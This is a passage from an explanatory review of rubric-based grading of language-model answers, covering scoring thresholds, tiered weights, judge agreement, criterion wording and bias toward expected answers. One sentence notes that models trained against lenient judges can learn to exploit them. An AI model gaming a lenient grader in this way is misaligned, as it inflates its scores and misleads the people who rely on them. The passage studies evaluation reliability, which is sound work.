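The threshold lowers both scores, but the ambulance criterion still adds only 0.05 because it has the same weight as every other criterion. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is, and they leave weighted criteria and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

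They chose ten because it was roughly the average for the physicians who answered some of the cases. But the physicians' median was nine, so at least half of their answers would have received no credit.

Across 11 models, the plain share ranged from 39.6% to 52.1% and the threshold score from 17.8% to 32.9%. The formula produces a gap of that size by itself. An answer that meets 15 criteria, well above the threshold, scores 50% on the first measure and 29% on the second. Zheng and colleagues take the gap as a sign that many answers collect scattered points without reaching ten, but the number of near misses is better evidence of this. In 2,608 of 27,500 cases, a model met eight or nine criteria and scored zero.

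The threshold was also meant to stop answers from relying on generic criteria, such as polite wording and disclaimers. Models met 60.2% of the generic criteria but only 38.8% of those specific to the case. In about half of the cases, an answer could reach ten on generic criteria alone, but this almost never happened.

A stricter approach is to cap the score of any answer that omits something critical to safety, however many other points it makes. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose this in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, but they haven't tested it. They cite a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the criteria with the highest weight. That study used just five scenarios, all deliberately difficult.

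If one expert decides which points are essential, rules of this kind can again reduce a good answer to zero, as happened with the F-16. Errors in matching also matter more. If a judge recognises each essential point correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, an answer that makes all six essential points will fail about 26% of the time, since 0.95⁶ is about 0.74. A strict rule is therefore safest with a very short list of points that several experts have agreed on, such as calling an ambulance.

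### GAMUT's tiers and penalties

GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta, limits how far minor points can compensate without going as far as a strict rule. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, collected 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what they see, such as what a dish is and how to make it. A language model drafted a list for each question and people revised it. The lists average 15.2 checks in three tiers:

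- Answer-critical checks cover what a correct answer must contain and make up 60% of the score.
- Valuable checks cover what would noticeably improve the answer and make up 30%.
- Context checks cover helpful background and make up 10%.

Each tier has its own score, so a long list of background facts can't outweigh the critical ones. An answer with all the critical content and nothing else scores 0.60, compared with 0.40 for one that covers everything else.

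Because each tier has a fixed share of the score, the value of a single check depends on how many others are in its tier. If a question has seven critical checks and one context check, each critical check is worth 0.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.09, while the context check is worth 0.10, more than any single critical check.

Importance can also depend on how points relate to each other. If a question asks which dishes use an ingredient, no particular dish is essential, so the list might have a critical check for naming at least two of seven dishes and a valuable check for each dish. For a process, the list also has a check that the steps are in the right order. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the questions needed some structure of this kind.

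The judge gives each check one of four verdicts. The score for a tier is:

(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

An answer that makes three of five critical points and omits the other two scores 3/5, or 0.60, for that tier. If it gets one of those two wrong instead, the score is (3 − 2) ÷ (3 + 1 + 2), or 0.17. The penalty reflects the view that a false statement harms the user more than omitting a point does.

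Which model scores higher can depend on that view. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 52.1% of all checks and contradicted 5.9%, while Claude Opus 4.8 met 45.3% and contradicted 2.6%. If we ignore the tiers and treat a contradiction as an omission, Gemini leads 58% to 52%. With the penalty, Claude leads 46% to 43%. Claude also leads in the official scores, 53.1% to 51.8%.

Omission was the main failure for all 14 models. It accounted for 82% to 94% of each model's failures, not counting points that an answer partly made. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%, leaving out 29.2% of the points and contradicting 4.1%. The weakest, Llama 3.2 11B, left out 68.3% and contradicted 8.3%.

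The design probably raises those percentages, because the judge counts a false statement only if it contradicts a point on the list. The results are good evidence that models leave out much of what the lists contain, but they can't show that omissions are more common than errors in the answers as a whole.

### When the rubric doesn't decide

Some rubrics have several criteria and no rule for trading them off. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) illustrates the problem with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A offers two ways to travel and discusses the cost, while Answer B briefly recommends one.

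| Criterion | A | B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first set of weights, and B wins by the same margin with the second. The rubric doesn't include weights, so the judge can get every criterion right and still have no basis for choosing a winner.

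Pan and colleagues tested what language models do in this situation. They told six models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, so the models didn't have to read the answers. They instructed the models to pick a winner only if that answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and not to use majority votes or invent weights.

The models judged every clear case correctly. But when each answer was better on at least one criterion, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases, depending on the model. In 577 instances, a model chose the same answer after the two were swapped, and that answer always won on more criteria. The models in effect gave all the criteria equal weight, which the instructions prohibited.

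Models that reason before answering broke the rule in only two of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning did not prevent unstated trade-offs when the rule was missing. Comparing pairs of answers without a trade-off rule, GPT-6.1-sol, the most capable judge in the study, named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicting cases, and in 119 of them (29.8% of the 400) it didn't state the trade-off it had made. With an explicit rule, it named no winners in the same 400 cases. The output format also changed between the two tests, but the result suggests that evaluators can prevent many unstated trade-offs by writing the rule down.

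A clear rule can still contradict a person's overall choice if it combines other people's verdicts. In another dataset, four people compared pairs of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues applied the same strict rule to each person's own verdicts on the three qualities, and the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average verdicts of the other three people instead, the result contradicted the person's choice in 28.8%.

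The 0.6% may be misleadingly low, because people who have already chosen a winner may mark the individual qualities to match. But the increase is large, and using one other person's verdicts instead of an average produced a similar increase. The rule stayed the same throughout, so all the added disagreement came from changing whose verdicts it used.

Evaluators who can't justify exact weights can state a range. For a third dataset, with four criteria, Pan and colleagues let each weight vary from 0.20 to 0.40 and named a winner only if it won with every permitted combination. This settled 756 comparisons that the strict rule had left open. These decisions disagreed with people's overall choices 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for those the strict rule could settle. They were less reliable, but readers could see that they depended on the chosen range of weights.

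### What a weight means and who should set it

When weights are added up, they set how much each omission counts relative to the others. The evaluator of the mould answers gave 8 points to the cleaner and 4 each to the waiting time and the silicone, in effect claiming that leaving out the cleaner is as bad as leaving out both of the others.

The votes in a pyramid measure how many people consider a point vital, but not how strongly they feel about it. If only one of five experts knows that bleach and vinegar produce a poisonous gas, a warning about it gets one vote, the same as a point that one expert merely finds interesting.

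Weights can also reflect how well a criterion separates good answers from poor ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary rubric points don't measure this, and that answers can get the same total by meeting different criteria. Its method estimates how hard each criterion is to meet and how sharply it distinguishes between answers, then infers an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. This is useful for training, but if it were used to measure completeness, points that every answer makes would hardly count, which is also the drawback of FinResearchBench II's second filter.

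Experts are the right people to say what will happen if an answer leaves something out. A chemist knows what the gas does, and a surveyor knows what a leak can do to a wall. But how bad one outcome is compared with another often depends on who has to live with it. A tenant moving out next week may reasonably care less about preventing new mould than a homeowner.

Finding out people's priorities can be hard. Pan and colleagues tried to work out 80 raters' weights from up to four of each rater's earlier choices. They found weights that fitted the choices of 78 raters, but decisions based on those weights were wrong in 16 of 106 later comparisons in which the rater had a clear preference.

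Most benchmarks have no real asker to consult, so the evaluator has to choose the weights on someone's behalf. The evaluator should say whose priorities the weights represent and check whether the ranking holds with other reasonable weights. If it doesn't, as with the two answers about getting to campus, it is better to publish the results for each criterion and let readers apply their own weights.

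## Deciding whether an answer makes a point

An answer earns credit only for the points the judge finds in it, however carefully the evaluator weights them. People and models often disagree about what counts as making a point, and much of that disagreement comes from how the criterion is worded.

### One criterion and three answers

The mould rubric gives six points to an answer that tells the user to air the room and wear gloves. Suppose three answers handle this advice differently:

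- The first states it: "Open the window and put on rubber gloves."
- The second implies it: "Bleach fumes irritate the lungs and the liquid burns skin, so protect yourself from both."
- The third states half of it: "Open the window before you start."

| How the evaluator handles the criterion | States it | Implies it | States half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met or not met, explicit statements only | 6 | 0 | 0 |
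| Met or not met, implied points count | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Half credit for a partly met criterion | 6 | 0, 3 or 6 | 3 |
| Two separate criteria worth 3 points each | 6 | 0, 3 or 6 | 3 |
| Reworded as "at least one of" the two | 6 | 0 or 6 | 6 |

Six points are 24% of the mould rubric's total, so these choices can change an answer's score considerably.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's software, the judge's default instructions are to accept points that an answer only implies. That suits a professional cleaner, who would read the second answer and put on gloves. Someone who has never used bleach might try not to splash it but not think to wear gloves.

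Half credit seems fairer to the third answer, but model judges agree less with people when it is allowed. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared grading with and without half credit on long research reports, using Macro F1 to measure agreement between model judges and people. The F1 for a verdict is high if the judge gives it in most of the cases where people do and in few others. Macro F1 averages this over the possible verdicts, and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with half credit as a third.

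*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 3,695 judgments of reports by AI research systems. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.89 with two possible verdicts and 0.81 with three. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell much further, from 0.87 to 0.63. The benchmark therefore counts a partly met criterion as not met.

Some of the drop is automatic, because random guessing among equally common verdicts gives a Macro F1 of about 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. Merging "partly met" with "not met" also hides disagreements between those two verdicts without resolving them, and it lowers scores. In ResearchRubrics, Google's research system scored 0.677 with half credit for partly met criteria and 0.615 without it, while Perplexity's scored 0.566 and 0.487. Leaving penalties aside, this means that partly met criteria carried about 12% to 16% of the available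 weight, and two-way grading treats all of that content as missing.

### How the wording decides the result

Splitting a compound criterion gives partial credit without a third verdict, but it can change scores substantially. Dixit and Hosseini replaced each compound criterion in HealthBench Professional with separate ones that shared its points equally, then had the same judge regrade the same answers.

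Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points in the conversations that had them, while splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 19 points. Scores fell in the first case because the answer met exactly one option in 52 of 219 "at least one" criteria, which earned full credit before the split and only a share afterwards. Splitting a penalty reduces the deduction in the same way, so most models' scores rose on MentalHealthBench, where over half of the "at least one" criteria are penalties. The ranking of the models stayed the same on both benchmarks.

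Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that none of this shows the original wording was wrong. "At least one of" is right when the options are substitutes, such as several cleaners that all kill mould, but not for fresh air and gloves, which do different jobs.

Separate criteria can also overlap in ways the judge isn't told about. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a model judge on RiceChem, a set of students' chemistry answers that teaching assistants had marked against 27 criteria. The judge matched the assistants in 81% of 819 decisions. But one question had separate criteria for fully explaining a relationship (two points) and partially explaining it (one point), and on the partial criterion the judge matched the assistants for only 5 of 32 answers.

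Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the known difficulty of partial credit, but the wording may be at least as much to blame. No student scored more than the total available without the extra point, which suggests that the assistants awarded one criterion or the other but not both. The judge saw each criterion on its own, and a full explanation contains a partial one. Accuracy was also low, at 45%, on the "partially explains" criterion of a similar pair in another question. "Explains the relationship partly but not fully" would have been clearer.

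Vague criteria leave the judge to set the standard. If the mould criterion asked for "adequate safety advice", one judge could accept advice to open a window and another could insist on gloves. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to criteria raised Macro F1 by one to three points. When a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. They think the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

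Specifying what doesn't count also helps. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, does this for likely near misses. For example, its rubric requires a report on an oil producer to compare the company with named competitors and specifies that an industry average is not enough.

A criterion that specifies a number can still be ambiguous. If it requires "ten minutes", the judge has to decide whether "ten to fifteen minutes" and "about a quarter of an hour" meet it. Rao and Callison-Burch instruct the judge to check for the specified range or an exact match, so good advice may fail a criterion that gives no range. Wording the criterion as "at least ten minutes, or as long as the label says" settles most of these cases in advance.

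Judges' scores can change with the wording even when the meaning stays the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that some grading methods gave noticeably different scores after a rubric was paraphrased or its criteria were reordered. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), replacing words in students' answers with synonyms reduced reliability more than typing errors did, although some of the replacements changed the meaning.

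### How closely model judges match people

A model's agreement with people means little unless we know how well people agree with each other on the same task. Three studies from 2026 report both figures. *BLUEX v2* uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts and three models check reports for FinResearchBench II. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* tests models told to adopt a persona.

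| Study | Judgments | Kappa, model and human | Kappa, human and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BLUEX v2* | 200 | 0.64 and 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Luan and colleagues | 4,052 | 0.69 (average) | 0.62 (average) |
| *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* | 2,443 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.62 |

The model judges did about as well as a second person in two of the studies and clearly worse in the exam study, where the human reviewers agreed unusually closely. The model judges in ResearchRubrics were also 12 to 17 points below the best human agreement.

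A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other by making fewer random mistakes. If two people each independently give the wrong verdict in 10% of cases, they will agree 82% of the time. A model that is independently wrong in 5% of cases will agree with either of them 86% of the time. But if the model and the people all make the same mistake, such as counting a point as made when the answer only hints at it, agreement will be high even though the verdicts are wrong.

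Agreement between models is a poor substitute for a comparison with people. In *RubricAtlas*, two model judges had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, but only 0.49 and 0.43 with the study's first author, who marked 300 decisions without seeing theirs. With a single human marker, nobody can tell whether the models or the person was wrong more often. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) suggests that agreement with people depends on the kind of judgment. When models rated answers for task quality, their agreement with people reached 88% of the human level, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

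Disagreement between models is more informative. The three analysts were split on 17% of the verdicts when Luan and colleagues' three models were unanimous, and on 60% when the models were split. The models were split on only 15% of the sample, so having people check those cases would find many of the doubtful verdicts with little work.

Even the direction of the models' errors varies. The judge in *BLUEX v2* was mostly too lenient, but *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found model judges stricter than experts, probably because they interpreted partly met criteria differently. At TREC, the models were stricter than the assessors one year and more lenient the next. Leniency is particularly risky in training, because models can learn to exploit it.

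Results also may not carry over from one question to another. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters marked students' answers to four economics tasks. Their agreement on the criterion about references, measured by alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.65 for one task and about 0.24 for the other three. An evaluator who tested the criterion only on the task with the highest agreement would have greatly overestimated its reliability on the others.

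### Why easy points are tempting

In their ResearcherBench test, Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword into groups that could overlap. The results show which kinds of criteria their two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed on.

| Kind of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 143 | 27.9% |
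| Enumeration | 27 | 4 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 12 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 600 | 21.5% |

The enumeration group is too small to support a conclusion. Its 27 pairs come from nine criteria applied to three systems, and two more disagreements would have put its rate above the overall average. The result for critical analysis is better supported. For these criteria, a grader must decide whether an answer assesses something's strengths or limitations, which takes more judgment than checking whether it mentions them.

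A benchmark's designers may therefore be tempted to replace criteria that require judgment with ones that are easy to check. In the mould rubric, "explains when cleaning is no longer worth repeating" could become "mentions replacing the silicone". Judges would probably agree more often, but an answer could earn the points by saying that some people replace their silicone, which doesn't help the user decide whether to replace theirs.

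The gain in reliability might be small. If Rao and Callison-Burch had removed every critical-analysis criterion, they would have lost 18% of their criteria and reduced disagreement only from 21.5% to 20.0%. Luan and colleagues' filter for unanimous verdicts removes disagreement directly, but it also removes important points that are hard to assess.

In ResearcherBench, the judges disagreed on 26% of verdicts about points labelled nice to have, compared with 19% for both supporting and core points. Dropping the disputed criteria would therefore have removed a larger share of the minor points, although it would still have removed some core ones.

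Designers can also keep the difficult criteria and report them differently. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* treats scores as reliable numbers only for qualities where the judge and people agreed well. Where agreement was moderate, it relies only on the direction of the result, and where agreement was low, it describes the results in words.

### Damaging answers to test the score

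Evaluators can also test matching without asking people for verdicts, by damaging an answer and checking whether its score falls. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this in *RubricRobustness*, using HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They changed already graded answers in three ways, by reversing the meaning of statements, deleting parts and adding irrelevant text, and then had the answers graded again.

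Reversing statements lowered scores sharply on both benchmarks, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If these slopes give the change in score per share of sentences altered, reversing a fifth of an answer's sentences would lower its score by about 0.08 on HealthBench and 0.11 on WildBench.

This is encouraging, but a judge could pass the test without applying the criteria properly. An answer that gives the opposite of the right advice looks bad, so a judge that relied on its overall impression would also mark it down. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead kept HealthBench answers unchanged and reversed the criteria. The judge changed its verdict accordingly in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

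Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since an answer that never mentions gloves fails both "tells the user to wear gloves" and "tells the user not to wear gloves". The results are still a reason to test whether a judge's verdicts depend on the criterion.

Irrelevant text had much less effect in *RubricRobustness*. Lowering the score by 25% often required changing more than 35% of the sentences. *RubricRobustness* counts this as a weakness, and it is one if the score is supposed to measure overall quality. But a completeness score shouldn't fall because of padding, since adding filler to an answer doesn't remove any of the required points.

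The most direct way to test a completeness score is to delete required content from an answer and check whether the score falls. If it barely falls, the score isn't measuring completeness. The abstract of *RubricRobustness* gives results for reversal and padding but no figure for deletion, so it doesn't establish that HealthBench or WildBench passes this test.

Deleting sentences at random can also give misleading results. Suppose an answer scores 0.80 and makes each point in one sentence. Deleting a quarter of its sentences should lower the score to about 0.60. If the answer makes each point twice, in separate sentences, both sentences will be deleted only about one time in sixteen, and the score should fall only to 0.75. A small drop could mean either that the judge credits points that are no longer there or that the answer is repetitive.

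*RubricAtlas* avoids this problem by deleting the material relevant to one question in the rubric. The deletions lowered scores on the affected questions, as they should, and padding produced no detectable increase. In the benchmark's grading method, the judge first selects the passages that bear on a question, software retrieves their exact text, and the judge must cite a passage for every point it marks as present. This may help because it makes it harder to give credit for something the answer doesn't contain, but a judge that overlooks a passage at the first step may wrongly mark its points as missing. The deletion test also covers only content that the rubric asks for.

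## How a fixed list favours the expected answer

A judge can match every point correctly and still give a good answer a low score, because the list describes the answer its writer expected. Suppose Answer C takes a different approach to the mouldy shower. It tells the user to cut out the old silicone, look for a leak behind the tiles, let the gap dry for two days, apply new mould-resistant silicone and run the fan after every shower. A routine reply only says to open the window, put on gloves, spray on diluted bleach and leave it for ten minutes.

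| Criterion | Points | Routine reply | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a cleaner that kills mould | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| Tells the user to air the room and wear gloves | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Says how long to leave the cleaner on | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Says to replace the silicone if the stain remains | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Explains how to keep the mould from coming back | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Recommends mixing bleach with another cleaner | −10 | 0 | 0 |
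| Score | | 18/25 = 0.72 | 7/25 = 0.28 |

If the mould has grown into the silicone, bleach won't remove the stain and Answer C is the better advice, yet it gets less than half the score. Its leak check and drying time earn nothing because they aren't on the list. Three criteria, worth 18 points in total, apply only to someone who uses a cleaner, so Answer C loses all 18 through the single decision not to use one. A strict judge might also refuse the four points for the silicone, because Answer C doesn't wait to see whether the stain remains, and that would reduce the score to 0.12.

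### Points nobody foresaw

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026), a paper on training models for creative work, argues that any rubric with a finite number of dimensions misses part of what it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation), because good work can have merits the evaluator never anticipated. How much this matters depends on how often lists leave out something important.

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in 85 rubrics from five collections. Three experts annotated each rubric, and this work produced a classification of eight kinds of fault. Two are relevant here. A rubric has missing criteria if it leaves at least one expected requirement unassessed. It is "misaligned or rigid" if it grades the wrong thing or is stricter than it needs to be.

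| Fault | Human-written rubrics | Model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | 47.4% | 36.7% |

These percentages are consistent with totals of 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, so they seem to cover only part of the 85. With 19 rubrics, the true rate of the first fault could plausibly be from about 41% to 81%. The category also combines rubrics that were too strict with rubrics that graded the wrong thing, and the figure doesn't show how many there were of each. The annotators agreed about this fault in 80% of comparisons, the lowest rate for any fault.

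The figure for missing criteria covers only requirements that the annotators expected to find, so it leaves out any point that neither they nor the rubric's writer thought of.

Qi and colleagues attribute the difference in rigidity to how people and models write criteria. People wrote sharper criteria but sometimes built in mistaken or overly strict assumptions. Models wrote criteria that were broader in coverage but vaguer, and 86.7% of their rubrics had subjective wording, compared with 52.6% of the human ones. A vague criterion such as "gives a workable way to remove the mould" would have let Answer C earn the eight points for the cleaner. But each judge would have had to decide what is workable, so making a list more open to unusual answers can make its scores less reliable.

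### When one route becomes a requirement

An evaluator who builds a list from a single good answer may include steps that just happen to be in that answer. Gunjal and colleagues recommend that rubrics capture the reasoning steps needed for a correct answer, as well as the facts and conclusions. This works if there is only one way to reach the correct answer. Li and colleagues prompt a model to treat the reference answer as authoritative and to write between 3 and 25 penalties, including for failing to match its quality. They warn the model against copying the reference, but it still has to work out which of the reference's features are essential.

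Judges that can see a reference answer add to the problem because they rely on it heavily. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested this with exam and textbook questions. Seeing the official solution reduced GPT-5.2's average marking error from about 13% of the available marks to 8%, while seeing a false solution raised the models' errors to between roughly 29% and 60%. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found similar behaviour in models that check the values AI agents enter into software tools. On two benchmarks, judges were 15 to 57 percentage points less likely to accept the correct value when the reference was changed to a wrong one.

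A subtler case is a reference that is also correct but shows only one of several valid lines of reasoning. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and software grade legal answers, gives some evidence on this from BenGER, a benchmark of German legal case solutions. BenGER's model judge, which compared each solution with a reference, disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by different reasoning from the reference's.

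Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, propose a way to find criteria that good answers don't need. Language models carry out two comparisons for each proposed criterion:

1. A model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then changes as little as possible so that the answer no longer meets it. Another model picks the better version.
2. A model writes the best answer it can that does not meet the criterion, starting from scratch, then edits it so that it does. Another model again picks the better version.

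The criterion is kept only if the version that meets it is judged better in both comparisons. One of their examples is the question of which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. In the first comparison, deleting the steps leaves only "Answer: (C)", which looks worse, so the criterion seems useful. In the second, the model writes that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. That is enough to settle the question, and splitting it into two steps doesn't improve it, so the criterion is dropped.

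The mould rubric's first criterion would probably fail in the same way. Deleting the cleaner from Answer A leaves it obviously incomplete, but the best answer without a cleaner might be Answer C, and adding bleach wouldn't improve it. Dropping the criterion would still be a mistake, because answers that recommend cleaning should get credit for naming a product that works. The test can show that a criterion isn't necessary for every good answer, but the evaluator then has to decide whether to delete it or add an alternative.

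Yang and colleagues also tested whether models can spot a bad criterion by reading the list. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked two models which version was better. On HealthBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the right version 40% of the time from the rubric text and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each version. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 15% to 76%. With only the text, both models did worse than chance, often preferring the rubric with the harmful criterion.

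This experiment used only the first kind of comparison, so it doesn't show how well the second works. Models also wrote and compared all the answers. If the model doing the comparing rates familiar answers higher, it will keep criteria that exclude unfamiliar ones.

### Points that only a minority would include

Panels often keep only the points that most members support. Suppose 30% of qualified experts consider a leak check essential, and a randomly chosen panel of five votes on it. The leak check has about a 16% chance of getting at least three votes, compared with 84% for a point that 70% of experts support. The vote therefore exaggerates the difference in support, and an answer that relies on several minority points can lose credit for nearly all of them.

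That is a good result if the minority is wrong. It is also reasonable for a list of basic safety requirements, such as HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, which Warner and colleagues say cover critical behaviours such as referring emergencies. But people go wrong when they treat a score on such a list as a measure of everything a good answer should contain.

Model judges may favour the majority view even without a vote. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which three examiners disagreed about how to mark something the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores at or near the majority's, and none reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible. The examiners disagreed about the same answer, so the study doesn't show how the judges would mark a student who answered in an unusual way.

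### Lists that move between countries

The clearest measurements concern medical criteria that assume a particular health system. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. A language model proposed changes with sources, a specialist accepted or rewrote them, and two other physicians reviewed the result. Of the 1,012 criteria that appear in both the adapted version and a plain machine translation, 772 are worded differently in the two.

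One consultation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, concerned sudden chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 (Japan's ambulance number), not to drive, and to use the #7119 advice line. The translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalised answers that didn't tell the user to take aspirin. The same answer scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the one adapted for Japan. Of 54 answers, three from each of 18 models, none met the translated criterion for calling an ambulance, which was worth nine points, while 48 met the adapted criterion.

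Hisada and colleagues measured the effect more widely by grading the same answers against both lists in the 44 cases where the user's messages were identical in both versions. The verdict changed for 17.7% of reworded criteria and for 25.5% of those adapted to Japanese practice. Some of these changes are noise, since verdicts also changed for 7.3% of criteria with identical wording.

Over all 79 cases, the models scored on average only 0.027 higher with the Japanese list than with the translated one. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.817, which means that about 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed order. But the change in score varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 0.078 with the Japanese list, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, lost 0.021, so the gap between them was smaller with the translated list.

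Over a third of the problems the team corrected during quality control were faults in the original rubrics rather than differences between countries. One rubric both gave seven points for stopping a medication and took off ten for it.

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion instead of stronger clinical evidence could build in regional biases and individual physicians' habits, which they consider especially serious for poorer countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a review of AI evaluation, lists Western clinical assumptions and the neglect of tropical diseases among the flaws they identified. It also notes that they proposed criteria based on clinical guidelines but did not run an evaluation, so the size of the effect is unknown.

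HealthBench's physicians came from 60 countries, which should limit the influence of any one country's habits, but doesn't make each list suitable everywhere. The Brazilian ambulance numbers were right for Brazil and became a fault only when the rubric was applied to Japan. Guidelines have the same limitation. A Kenyan guideline, for example, may assume drugs and tests that another country lacks. Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem for China by starting from Chinese clinical practice instead of translating foreign cases.

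### How much of the bias anyone has measured

The most direct test would have experts rate answers without a list, then compare the rubric scores of original and routine answers that they rated equally highly. No published study appears to have done this. In law, where examiners must accept defensible alternatives, Nagl found no automatic grader that had been tested on such alternatives.

There are good arguments that fixed lists favour expected answers, but few studies have measured this bias. JHealthBench-L comes closest to doing so, because it scores the same answers against two lists, one of which physicians had approved for the Japanese setting. But most of the answers that lost credit were conventional by Japanese standards, so the study doesn't show how an answer that was original in Japan too would score on either list.

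### The case for convention

There may be good reasons for a list to favour the usual answer. Medical conventions often exist because someone tested the alternatives or because patients came to harm. Kaul and Khurshid's check of HealthBench Professional found guideline support for most of its clinical criteria, so an answer that doesn't meet one of them usually doesn't follow published advice either. Even Answer C has risks. Replacing the silicone is unnecessary if the mould is only on the surface, and a badly fitted strip can let water into the wall.

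Unsound departures from the list are also likely to outnumber sound ones. Suppose 100 answers depart from the list and ten of them are sound. If a judge accepts nine of those ten but also a fifth of the other 90, it will credit nine good answers and 18 bad ones, so two thirds of the extra credit will go to bad advice.

Model judges may be worse than that at noticing serious mistakes. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model judge marked three model-written legal judgments for a professional exam. It had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores between 8 and 37.

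These are good reasons to require a justification for an unusual answer, but not to give it no points. Under German examination law, examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the student argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. They may still give it fewer points than a better-argued one. The mould rubric could apply the same principle by giving the eight points to any answer that names a suitable cleaner or explains why cleaning won't work. Answer C would have to add that bleach can't reach mould inside the silicone, which would also help the reader.

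Judging an omission is fairest when the evaluator has recorded the reason for each criterion. If skipping a step could injure someone, a judge should demand a strong argument for leaving it out. If the step is listed only because the reference answer included it, leaving it out needs little justification.

### Giving credit for other routes

The simplest remedy is to list acceptable alternatives within a criterion, as *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* does for the Nobel Prize winners. This works well for questions with a few known answers, but it is harder to do when a different valid approach changes which later steps are needed.

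Mathematical proofs show how a fixed list favours the expected answer. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write proofs for olympiad problems and used Gemini 3 Pro to write a seven-point grading scheme for each problem. Their example scheme, for a problem about a sequence of numbers, gives one point for an inequality, four for showing that the sequence is bounded and two for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn nothing and caps the mark for certain incomplete proofs.

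Someone might prove directly that the sequence repeats. A repeating sequence takes only finitely many values, so the proof also shows that the sequence is bounded. A judge that looked for a separate section on boundedness could still withhold four of the seven points. Graders can avoid this by first checking whether a proof is complete and correct, giving it full marks if it is, and using the checkpoints only for partial credit. They can't do the same with advice about mould, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a plan will work.

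Law examinations are closer to ordinary questions. Nagl recommends that a rubric include a separate path for each defensible solution, using a two-part case to show why. Question A is worth four points and question B six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who defensibly answers no has nothing to say about B. That student can get at most 40% of the marks if the work is marked out of ten, but can get full marks for much less work if it is marked out of four.

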